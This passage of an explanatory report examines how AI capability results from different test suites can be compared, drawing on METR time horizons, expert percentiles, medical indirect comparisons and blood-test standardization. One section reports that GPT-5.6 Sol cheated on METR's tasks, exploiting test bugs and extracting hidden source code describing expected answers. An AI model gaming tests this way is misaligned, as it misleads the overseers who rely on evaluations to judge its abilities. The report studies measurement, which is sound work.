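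METR's choices can instead make its horizons longer. Its contractors are new to each task, so they take longer than employees who know the project, and METR thinks its task lengths are probably too high for an expert who has that knowledge. For other fields, METR had to use other people. In its study of nine benchmarks, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on questions from a set of mathematics problems. For a school mathematics contest, he estimated the times of someone ranked roughly in the top 250 in the United States, and noted that the very best contestants would be faster. A model's horizon on that contest is therefore longer than it would be if it were based on the best contestants' times.

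Finally, many task lengths are uncertain. METR compared people who had completed the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of its best estimate of the true length. When nobody had completed the task and a researcher estimated its length, the factor was about four. The lengths of the longest tasks in a suite are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One of METR's corrections for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

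Testers could separate some of these causes with a few more tests. They could give Opus 4.6 a large token budget on Lyptus's tasks to measure the effect of the token limit, and ask the same professionals to complete a sample of tasks from both suites to measure the difference between the two groups of people. Any remaining gap would come mostly from the tasks.

### What changed when METR replaced its own suite

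METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite is a useful check, because the organisation, the method and many of the tasks stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests.

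| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Nearly all the new values were within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. But the ratios between models also changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. If one organisation's careful revision can change results this much, two developers who write their suites separately should expect larger differences.

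Two months later, METR found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Such errors matter most for the best models, whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve.

### How the scoring of cheating changes a horizon

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended far more on a scoring rule than on the tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

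| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Excluding the runs with cheating produced a very uncertain estimate because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

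A developer that never looks for cheating counts it as success by default, which could make its model's horizon appear more than 20 times as long as it would under METR's usual rule. The right rule also depends on the hazard. Breaking out of a programming test is weak evidence of programming skill, but finding an unplanned way into the target in a hacking test may be evidence of the skill the tester wants to measure. Two developers therefore need to agree on a rule and on how hard to look for violations before they compare horizons.

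### Where the scale runs out

A horizon is reliable only if the model fails enough of the suite's tasks. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the suite it introduced in January 2026. AISI's hacking suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

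In November 2026 METR published an update that, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

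Human time is a poorer scale for work that is hard to grade automatically. A program can check whether software runs, but a person has to judge whether a research idea is useful, and another tester's judges may be stricter. Many steps in planning an attack are also hard to grade automatically.

### Why growth rates may agree when levels do not

Estimates of how fast horizons are growing have differed less than the horizons themselves. AISI's 80% hacking horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculated that METR's 80% software horizon, excluding Mythos Preview, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Peters's first study found a doubling time of about five months, even though its 6-minute horizon was far below METR's. Horizons on visual computer use were much shorter than those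 on software but were growing about as fast.

An error that multiplies every task length by the same number does not change the doubling time. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour in January and two hours in May. If the people who set the task lengths had been twice as fast, the horizons would have been 30 minutes and one hour, still one doubling in four months. METR makes a similar argument in a post on the method's limits. For example, using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen tasks with several timings by about 25%, but METR considers the long-run growth rate more important than any one model's horizon.

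An independent reanalysis supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

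The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose testers measure short tasks correctly but overestimate eight-hour tasks by a factor of two. A model family whose true horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year has doubled its horizon three times, or once every four months. The testers would see a rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, or one every three months. This could happen because the lengths of most of METR's longest tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler suggests a related possibility, that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, but the available data could not test this.

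Changing the task suite can also change the estimated growth rate. METR's revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. How closely AISI and METR agree also depends on when their estimates are compared. In November 2025, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months, not 4.7.

Time horizons may grow more slowly on real work than on test suites. Naam's critical essay from November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures on how its own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on this work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real research is messier. The figures come from one company, and he compared them with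 a projection, not with METR's measurements of the same models. They are still a reason not to assume that horizons grow at the same rate in every field.

An official deciding on safeguards for one model needs to know that model's time horizon, which even a reliable growth rate doesn't provide. If two suites give estimates that differ by a factor of four, the estimates are two doublings apart. At five months per doubling, that is a ten-month difference in when models would reach a given horizon.

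### Expert percentiles on the virology test

A percentile compares a model directly with a group of people, without measuring how long they take. SecureBio used percentiles for its Virology Capabilities Test. It recruited expert virologists, let them search the internet, and gave each one questions from their own specialties. The experts answered about 22% correctly on average, while o3 scored 44% on the full test.

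These two averages are not quite comparable because no expert answered every question, so SecureBio compared the model with each expert separately, using only the questions that expert had answered. The percentile is the share of experts the model beat, which was 94% for o3.

Matching questions to specialities makes this a demanding comparison. If SecureBio had given every virologist the same mixture of questions, many would have faced problems outside their field. They would probably have scored lower, raising o3's percentile without any change in its answers.

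The percentile also depends on whom the tester recruits. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 14 points, a model that scores 44% is ahead of about 94% of them. If another tester recruits virologists with more laboratory experience, who average 34% with the same spread, the same score puts the model ahead of only 76%. The model's percentile would be higher if the group included students, or if the experts made little effort, as the military applicants who took NAEP may have done.

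Two developers' percentiles are comparable only if their experts come from the same population and work under the same conditions. If one model beats 90% of virologists on one private test suite and another beats 90% of biology graduates on a second, the percentiles are equal but refer to different groups of people. Treating the two results as equivalent would be statistical moderation, with all its weaknesses. Small groups also add chance error, since each person in a group of 25 experts accounts for four percentile points.

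Percentiles also stop being informative sooner than scores do. Once a model beats every expert in the group, a stronger successor gets the same 100%, even if it answers twice as many questions correctly. Developers should publish the model's score and the experts' scores along with the percentile, so readers can see how far ahead the model is.

It would be better to have the same experts take both private suites. If 20 virologists score one logit lower on suite B than on suite A, the analyst can use that difference to put both models on one scale, as with a reference model. The experts would see both developers' tasks, so both companies would have to trust them.

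This link is still valid only if the gap between the suites is the same for people and for models. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. If B's tasks are harder for people only because they require more reading, they may be no harder for models, and the link would then overstate model Y's ability by a logit. The differences between people and models are probably larger than those between model families, so a few reference models would be a valuable check on any link through experts.

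### Placing groups of people on Epoch's scale

An analyst could also place groups of people on the Epoch Capabilities Index by entering each group's benchmark scores as if the group were a model. Readers could then see which models had passed groups such as the general public, graduates and leading experts.

The position of a tier would depend heavily on the benchmarks its members had taken. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Index, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Suppose members of the public solve 80% of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but score 20% on WeirdML's machine learning problems. The first result would put them at about 152 (145.4 + ln 4 / 0.21) and the second at about 128 (145.4 − ln 4 / 0.08). This 24-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

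For an AI model, scores on dozens of benchmarks average out much of this unevenness. People have usually taken far fewer benchmarks, and a different group has taken each one. The experts who took a virology test are not the people who took a mathematics contest, so an "expert" tier would combine the best scores of several groups and would not describe any particular person. Adding more benchmarks would not solve this unless the same people took them.

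In a hazard test, a tier would be more useful if it matched the people who might pose the threat. A developer worried about novices could recruit science graduates with no laboratory training, and one worried about skilled attackers could recruit people with doctorates in the field. If two developers recruited for the same tier, with the same recruitment rules, time limits and payment, each could report whether its model outperformed that kind of person on its own tasks, although the size of the lead would still depend on the tasks.

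## Indirect comparisons of medical treatments

Doctors often have to choose between two drugs that nobody has tested against each other. Song, Altman and colleagues (2003) point out in *Validity of indirect comparison for estimating efficacy of competing interventions* that placebo-controlled trials are often enough to get a drug approved. Companies may therefore have little reason to pay for a trial against a rival's product. Medical researchers instead compare the two drugs through the placebo, much as a tester can compare models X and Y through the reference model R. They have done this for decades and checked many of the results against direct trials.

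### Subtracting the two effects

The standard method comes from Bucher and colleagues (1997), in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*. If one trial compares drug V with a placebo and another compares drug W with a placebo, then:

effect of V relative to W = (effect of V relative to placebo) − (effect of W relative to placebo)

variance of the result = variance of V's effect + variance of W's effect

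The effect is usually a log odds ratio, which is the log-odds of the outcome with the drug minus the log-odds with the placebo. The variance is the square of the standard error. The variances add because the trials are separate, which makes their chance errors independent.

Suppose both drugs are meant to prevent an illness, and each trial has 200 patients in each group.

| Trial | Fell ill on the drug | Fell ill on the placebo | Log odds ratio | Variance |
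|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug V | 20% | 40% | −0.98 | 0.052 |
| Drug W | 10% | 15% | −0.46 | 0.095 |

The indirect estimate is −0.98 − (−0.46) = −0.52, so the odds of illness are about 40% lower with V than with W. The standard error is √(0.052 + 0.095) = 0.38, and the 95% interval runs from −1.27 to 0.23. V is probably better, but the trials don't rule out that W is better.

The placebo groups show that patients in V's trial were far more likely to fall ill, whatever they took. Someone who ignored those groups would see that 20% fell ill on V and only 10% on W, and would wrongly choose W. The log odds ratio would be 0.81 in W's favour, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.39, so the wrong answer would be statistically significant.

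*Indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Glenny, Altman and colleagues, 2005) tested this naive comparison by drawing random samples from a large stroke trial to create small trials of aspirin against placebo and heparin against placebo. It estimated the difference between aspirin and heparin in several ways, repeated the process 1,000 times, and concluded that the naive method was liable to bias and gave intervals that were too narrow. Someone who concludes that two AI models are equally capable because one scored 73% on suite A and the other scored 73% on suite B makes the same mistake.

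Subtraction removes only some of the differences between trials. According to *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, the trials can differ in ways that affect how patients would fare regardless of treatment, but not in ways that affect how they respond to it. V's patients were sicker, but this doesn't matter if V would have changed the log-odds by the same amount in healthier patients.

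Indirect comparisons also need more data. If researchers split a fixed number of patients between two placebo trials instead of putting them all in one direct trial, each trial's estimate has twice the variance. The indirect comparison adds these two variances, so its variance is four times that of the direct trial. Glenny and colleagues likewise found that an indirect comparison needs four times as many trials of similar size to have the same statistical power as a direct one.

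Bucher and colleagues applied their method to two treatments that prevent a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64, a much smaller benefit. On the logarithmic scale the gap is 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.34, so it could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The use of different measures may also explain part of the gap, because odds ratios show a larger effect than risk ratios when an illness is common. Bucher and colleagues advised researchers to look for direct comparisons and to treat indirect ones as weaker evidence.

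### From one path to a network

Most illnesses have more than two treatments, and trials may connect them by several routes. Network meta-analysis combines all the routes in one calculation. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six treatments, where trials have compared nine of the 15 possible pairs. The analysis estimates all 15 differences and forces them to be consistent, so that the difference between the first and third treatments equals the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. Separate analyses of each pair wouldn't guarantee this, and could fail to identify a best treatment.

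When a pair of treatments has both direct and indirect evidence, the analyst averages the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise estimate counts more. If the direct estimate is −0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and the indirect estimate is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, the direct estimate gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is −0.26, with a standard error of 0.18.

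*Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook published by the medical review organisation Cochrane, sets out the conditions for trusting an indirect comparison. One is transitivity, which means that the sets of trials are alike, on average, in everything that changes the size of the treatment effects. The common comparator must also be the same in each set. Suppose one set of trials compares dietary advice from a dietitian with advice from a doctor, and another compares advice from a dietitian with advice from a nurse. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in the first set and monthly in the second, the dietitian's advice is two different treatments, and an indirect comparison of doctors with nurses may be wrong.

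Consistency means that the direct and indirect estimates of the same difference agree, apart from chance. Researchers judge transitivity by reading about the trials, but they test consistency using the results, which must include some direct evidence. The review *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* notes that researchers can't assess consistency without direct evidence, so confidence in the comparison depends on a careful check that the trials are similar. Two private hazard suites linked only through R have no direct evidence, so their consistency can't be tested either.

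Network meta-analysis is now routine in decisions about which drugs a health service should pay for, but it still has critics. When Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence used it in draft guidance on depression, 23 members of Parliament signed a motion calling it "a flawed methodology". Ades and colleagues defend the method but warn that most direct comparisons in these networks rest on one or two trials. If treatment effects vary a lot between trials, an estimate from so few trials can be far from the average effect even when the analyst's assumptions are true.

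### How often direct and indirect results disagree

Song and colleagues (2003) found 44 comparisons with both direct evidence and independent indirect evidence. The two kinds of evidence disagreed significantly in three cases, about as many as chance alone would produce. One of these disagreements is instructive because the researchers could explain it.

One comparison tested whether paracetamol with codeine relieves pain after surgery better than paracetamol alone. Thirteen direct trials showed a clear benefit of 6.97 points from adding codeine. The indirect comparison, through 43 placebo-controlled trials, showed no clear benefit (−1.16 points, interval −6.95 to 4.64). Most of the direct trials used 600 to 650 mg of paracetamol and 60 mg of codeine, while many of the placebo trials used about half as much of each. When the analysts kept only the trials with the higher doses, the indirect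 estimate rose to 5.72 points and no longer differed significantly from the direct one, but its interval was so wide that this agreement is weak evidence.

A token budget is like a dose in this respect. Even a reader who knows that two testers gave R different budgets would need new runs to correct for the difference.

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) found more disagreement in a larger study, *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*. It examined 112 networks, each made up of two treatments and a common comparator, with 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients in all. Direct and indirect estimates disagreed significantly in 16 networks, or 14% (95% interval 9% to 22%). Chance would have produced about six such disagreements if every network had been consistent.

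Direct and indirect estimates disagreed more often when there were fewer trials and when the outcome was a matter of judgement, such as a rating of symptoms. In the 65 networks that compared a newer or stronger treatment with an older or weaker one, the indirect estimates were not consistently too high or too low, so a standard correction couldn't fix them.

Direct trials had found a significant difference in 39 of the networks, but in 14 of these the difference was no longer significant once the researchers added the indirect evidence. Adding it produced a significant result in only three of the other 73. Song and colleagues therefore advise analysts to check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree before combining them.

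*Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues, 2021) tested 201 larger networks, each with at least four treatments. It too found significant inconsistency in 14% of networks, and in 20% with a looser threshold of p < 0.10. Unlike the 2011 study, it found no important difference between subjective and objective outcomes.

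Besides the 14% that the tests flagged, some of the other 86% may be inconsistent, because the tests often miss real inconsistency. Veroniki and colleagues estimate that between 12% and 20% of networks are truly inconsistent, if the test detects 50% to 80% of such cases. An indirect comparison in medicine is usually not badly wrong, but a careful reader should allow for roughly a one in six chance that the network behind it is inconsistent.

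Readers may not be able to tell from trial reports which indirect comparisons to distrust. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) studied whether scores for the similarity of the trials could predict the gap between direct and indirect estimates, and concluded in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* that the scores were not accurate enough. Even with detailed reports of two hazard tests, readers may be unable to tell whether to distrust a comparison between them.

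### Adjusting for different patients

If two trials had different mixes of patients, an analyst can sometimes adjust for the difference. Suppose drug V lowers the log-odds of illness by 1.2 in severe cases and 0.6 in mild ones. In V's trial 80% of patients were severe, so its average effect was roughly 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.08. Drug W had an effect of 0.9 in a trial where only 20% were severe. V looks better by 0.18. But if the analyst reweights V's patients to match the mix in W's trial, V's effect falls to 0.72, and W looks better by 0.18.

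This is called a matching-adjusted indirect comparison. It requires records of individual patients from one trial but only a summary of the patients in the other. A related method fits a regression to the individual records and uses it to predict how V would have done among W's patients.

Both methods have drawbacks. In the example, the few mild cases in V's trial now carry most of the weight, so 100 patients provide only about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. The analyst also has to know which characteristics change the treatment effect, and both trials must have recorded them. Ades and colleagues add that reviews seldom have enough trials to identify these characteristics. Three-quarters of the meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews up to 2008 had seven studies or fewer, while the usual minimum for relating effects to trial characteristics is ten.

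A developer could adjust its own results in this way if a rival published the mix of topics in its suite. If suite A were 80% virology and 20% chemistry, and suite B the reverse, the developer of A could reweight its tasks to match B. Its 50 tasks would then give only about as much precision as 15 equally weighted tasks. The adjustment would match the suites on topic but not on the difficulty of the tasks within each topic, so the analyst would still need R.

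Some researchers apply the same adjustments to trials that share no comparator, such as when every patient in both trials received the new drug. These comparisons are doubtful because, without a placebo group in each trial, differences between the trials don't cancel out, and the analyst must adjust for every characteristic that affects the outcome, including unmeasured ones. Comparing two private suites with no shared model would require adjusting for everything that makes a task hard.

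### Meta-analysis of AI test results

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly in medicine. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used network meta-analysis because studies had reached conflicting conclusions about the models' medical accuracy.

*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* reports a pooled accuracy for each model in addition to a network meta-analysis. GPT-4 averaged 82.7% over 45 results, and LLaMA-70B scored 82.4% in a single study. These figures come from different mixtures of exams, so LLaMA-70B may have matched GPT-4 only because its exam was easier. Comparing the two figures repeats the naive comparison of one group from each trial.

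*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 review of AI agent evaluations, avoided a meta-analysis of scores because the benchmarks' designs differed too much. Comparing two developers' private hazard results means comparing two unpaired sets of results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a 2026 guide to small AI tests, recommends no interval for this kind of comparison, which it describes as uncommon in AI evaluation.

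With enough data, researchers can study why results vary instead of averaging over the differences. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) analysed 64,380 records of software agents. It treated each of 126 configurations as a separate study, measured the effects of the agents' behaviour within each one, and checked whether the model family or the surrounding software explained the differences in those effects. Hazard testing has far fewer than 126 comparable configurations, so a similar analysis would have too little data.

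### How uncertain the link through R is

The method of Bucher and colleagues also gives the uncertainty of the indirect comparison between X and Y. Each suite corresponds to a trial, each model to a treatment, and R to the placebo. The estimated gap between X and Y, calculated through R, was one logit. Suppose each suite has 50 independent tasks and each model attempts every task once. The variance of a model's log-odds is 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the model's success rate.

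| Result | Success rate | Variance with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| X on suite A | 73% | 0.1017 |
| R on suite A | 50% | 0.0800 |
| Y on suite B | 73% | 0.1017 |
| R on suite B | 27% | 0.1017 |
| Total | | 0.385 |

The standard error is √0.385, or about 0.62 logits, so the 95% interval is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.62, or about −0.2 to 2.2. Y could be slightly weaker than X, or its odds of success on any task could be up to about nine times X's.

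The naive comparison would look more precise, with a standard error of only 0.45. Because both models scored 73%, it would estimate the gap as 0, with an interval from −0.9 to 0.9 that excludes the true gap of one logit.

If the estimate is exactly 1, its confidence interval excludes zero only when the standard error is below 1 / 1.96, or 0.51. With these success rates the total variance is 19.26 / n, so each suite needs at least 74 tasks. If the true value is 1, a comparison of that size would still produce an estimate below 1 about half the time, and the interval would then include zero. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, each suite needs about 150 tasks.

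Using more reference models would also reduce the standard error. Testing four models with scores like R's on both suites would partly average out their chance errors and lower the standard error to 0.50, just low enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero with 50 tasks. Adding more reference models could never lower it below 0.45, because X and Y would still have only 50 results each.

**Shared task effects.** These calculations assume that Y's and R's results on suite B are independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. If tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, a sample of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the error. With a correlation of 0.3 between the models' scores on each suite, the standard error would be 0.52, and 52 tasks per suite would be enough instead of 74.

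Accounting for the tasks in the analysis can also change the estimate. In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, which used 83 practice questions from a British neurology exam, Gemini answered 78 correctly and Claude 66. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a gap of 1.39 logits, with a standard error of 0.54. The study gave each question its own difficulty, shared by all the models, and found an odds ratio of 10.84, which is 2.38 logits with a standard error of about 0.82. The gap is larger because this method compares the models' odds of answering a given question correctly, rather than their odds averaged over easy and hard questions. An indirect comparison shouldn't subtract one type of estimate from the other.

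Similarities between tasks reduce precision. Suppose the 50 tasks come from ten scenarios with five tasks each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if the results were independent. The standard error rises to 0.83, and each suite needs about 135 tasks for the confidence interval to exclude zero.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce all of the uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates a model's lasting ability from its particular strengths on one benchmark, and points out that more tasks average out only the errors tied to tasks. Suppose each of the four results in the table typically differs by 0.3 logits from what the model's general ability implies, and these differences are independent. Together they add an error of √4 × 0.3 = 0.6 logits. Even with unlimited tasks, the interval would then run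 from about −0.2 to 2.2, the same as with 50 tasks and no such differences. To narrow it further, an official would need results from more suites.

### Patients are randomized, but developers choose tasks

The comparison with medicine fails in an important way because the developer chooses the tasks in the suite, and may do so after seeing how its own model does. A drug company can't reserve its drug for the patients most likely to recover, because a trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random. The developer's choice of tasks is a problem even though X and R attempt the same ones, which makes them more closely matched than two random groups of patients.

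Suppose Y solves 37 of the 50 tasks in suite B and R solves 13, so Y leads by 2.1 logits. Y solves 27 tasks that R doesn't. If Y's developer drops ten of those as unsuitable, Y has solved 27 of the remaining 40 tasks and R still has 13. Y's lead falls to 1.5 logits, and the indirect comparison through R now places Y about 0.6 logits too low. The developer could do this in good faith, believing that tasks that are easy for its model are uninformative. It could avoid the problem by fixing the list of tasks before running any model, or by letting an outsider draw the tasks at random from a larger pool.

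Medical trials share some of this weakness, because random assignment doesn't make their patients typical of everyone with the illness. But the trials of drugs V and W usually enrol people with the same disease, whereas two developers may disagree about what a biological or cyber hazard test should contain.

Direct comparisons are much quicker in AI testing than in medicine, where a new trial can take years. If X also ran on suite B, with 50 additional attempts, the expected gap between X and Y would still be one logit, but its standard error would be only 0.43. The interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8, which excludes zero. The indirect comparison through R required 100 additional attempts, and its interval still included zero.

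With the extra run, one could also check consistency by comparing X's lead over R on the two suites. With 50 tasks in each suite, the difference between the two leads has a standard error of about 0.6 logits, so the check would reliably detect only a disagreement well above 1.2 logits.

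## Reference materials and laboratory comparisons in blood testing

Blood laboratories can link their results more directly than drug trials can, because each laboratory can measure part of the same sample. Since the 1990s, they have used shared samples to make results comparable for HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes.

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached. The share of haemoglobin in this form reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous 8 to 12 weeks. In 1993 a large US study, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, showed that patients' risk of complications depends on how well they control their blood sugar, as measured by HbA1c. Doctors wanted to base treatment targets on the trial, but Little's *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization* reports that results from different methods and laboratories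 were not comparable at the time. A patient told to stay below 7% might have met the target at one laboratory and missed it at another.

### How laboratories brought HbA1c results together

Some HbA1c methods separate molecules by electric charge and others by structure, so they measure slightly different things. The US standardization programme, now called NGSP, began in 1996. According to Little and Rohlfing, its goal was to make every laboratory's results match those of the 1993 trial and a later British trial. It worked with manufacturers so that their instruments would give roughly the same result as the 1993 trial's laboratory would have given for the same blood.

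The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) set up a working group in 1995 to develop a reference method for glycated haemoglobin based on an exact definition. The method counts only haemoglobin with glucose attached at the end of the protein's beta chain. *Establishment and international comparison of reference methods for glycated hemoglobin*, a 2026 paper, describes one version, in which an enzyme cuts the protein into pieces and an instrument compares the signals from end pieces with and without glucose. To convert the signals into amounts, the laboratory first measures mixtures in known proportions and fits a straight line.

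The two systems give different numbers for the same blood. *Association between Glycosylated Hemoglobin and Serum Uric Acid*, a study based on a US health survey, gives the master equation that converts between them:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.1522

An IFCC result of 48 mmol/mol means that 4.8% of the haemoglobin has glucose attached at the defined place. The equation converts this to an NGSP result of 6.5%, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The NGSP figure is higher because the trial's method could not separate HbA1c from some other substances. Modern instruments can, but *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* explains that laboratories still adjust their results to the older scale for consistency. Ratios also differ between the scales. If a patient's IFCC result doubles from 40 to 80 mmol/mol, the NGSP result rises only from 5.8% to 9.5%.

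NGSP values and IFCC values are therefore different kinds of quantity. The IFCC value is a proportion of molecules, which does not depend on how it is measured. The NGSP value is defined as the result that the trial's procedure would have given, so if a better instrument gives a different result, that result has to be adjusted to match.

The master equation holds only if neither system drifts, so the two systems' reference laboratories keep measuring shared samples. The IFCC also sends its reference laboratories at least three kinds of control sample a year. In the 2026 paper, one laboratory's repeated measurements of these samples from 2018 to 2024 had a standard deviation of 0.8% to 2.4% of the result. For routine instruments, the US survey used monthly NGSP samples and required the standard deviation of the differences to be no more than 0.229.

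Little, Rohlfing and Sacks (2019), in *The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program*, report large differences between methods before standardization and a marked improvement afterwards. Newer figures show that some disagreement remains. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* puts the bias of individual laboratories between −3% and +2.5% of the result. For a patient whose true NGSP value is 6.5%, laboratories' average results would run from about 6.3% to 6.7%. A European trial sent the same two levels of HbA1c to 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries, which used methods from 24 manufacturers. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* reports low bias overall in this trial, although some countries and methods did better than others.

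### Certified reference materials and commutability

A certified reference material is a stable substance with a certified value and a stated uncertainty. Manufacturers calibrate their instruments with these materials. A patient's result is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. For HbA1c, the chain runs from the known mixtures to the reference method, then to the manufacturer's calibration material, the hospital's instrument and the patient's result.

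An error near the start of the chain affects everyone further along. *Calibration*, a review of laboratory practice, cites a Mayo Clinic study of blood calcium tests, which estimated that an uncorrected bias of 0.1 mg/dL would cost between $8 and $31 per patient.

*Descriptive Epidemiology of Diabetes Prevalence and HbA1c Distributions* shows how shared samples can correct such biases in Japanese laboratories. The researchers sent standard samples to every centre, fitted a line to each centre's readings and used it to adjust the patients' results. For example, if a centre reads standards of 5%, 7% and 9% as 5.5%, 7.9% and 10.3%, its readings are 1.2 times the correct value, minus 0.5. A patient's reading of 7.3% then becomes (7.3 + 0.5) / 1.2, or 6.5%.

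This correction works only if the reference material is commutable, meaning that each method responds to the material as it does to patients' samples. Suppose two methods both give 50 for a patient's sample. The reference material also has a true value of 50, but its preservative makes the second method read 40. The manufacturer of that method multiplies all its results by 1.25 to match the material's certified value. The second method now gives 50 for the material but 62.5 for the patient. The calibration has created a disagreement with the first method, which still gives 50 for the patient.

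Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of methods. A material that works for two methods may give wrong results with a third. Researchers therefore have to measure the material and a set of patients' samples with each method, then check whether the material's results follow the same pattern as those of the patients' samples.

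Reference materials can introduce errors into tests for cytomegalovirus, which can cause serious illness in transplant patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) standard for measuring the virus's DNA is made from virus grown in tissue culture. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* found that whole blood affected the reading for this standard, so a laboratory that used it to calibrate a whole-blood test could get inaccurate results for its patients. A commercial material made from a cultured strain had a similar problem, and the same strain is common in the samples that organisations use to check laboratories. Manufacturers use cultured virus because collecting enough from patients is hard.

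Researchers don't routinely check commutability. *Standardization in laboratory medicine* lists the reference materials behind a Spanish quality programme. Of the seven entries made from serum or tissue, one was commutable, two were not, and the commutability of the other four was unknown.

A commutable material can bring different methods' results much closer together. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* examined a standard for a protein that doctors measure when they suspect iron deficiency. The standard behaved like patients' samples in all six methods tested. After the manufacturers recalibrated with it, the differences between the methods' results for a single patient fell from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L.

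Well-calibrated methods can still disagree for some patients. *Interactions between kidney disease and diabetes* notes that HbA1c methods agree very well on samples without unusual forms of haemoglobin or interfering substances. A patient who has inherited such a form may get different results from two certified methods. This resembles differential item functioning, in which a task is unusually hard for one model family.

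### Proficiency testing

Laboratories find out whether their results agree with others' through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends parts of one sample to many laboratories. The organiser converts each result x into a z score:

z = (x − assigned value) / standard deviation

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. The table shows scores for an HbA1c sample with an assigned value of 50 mmol/mol.

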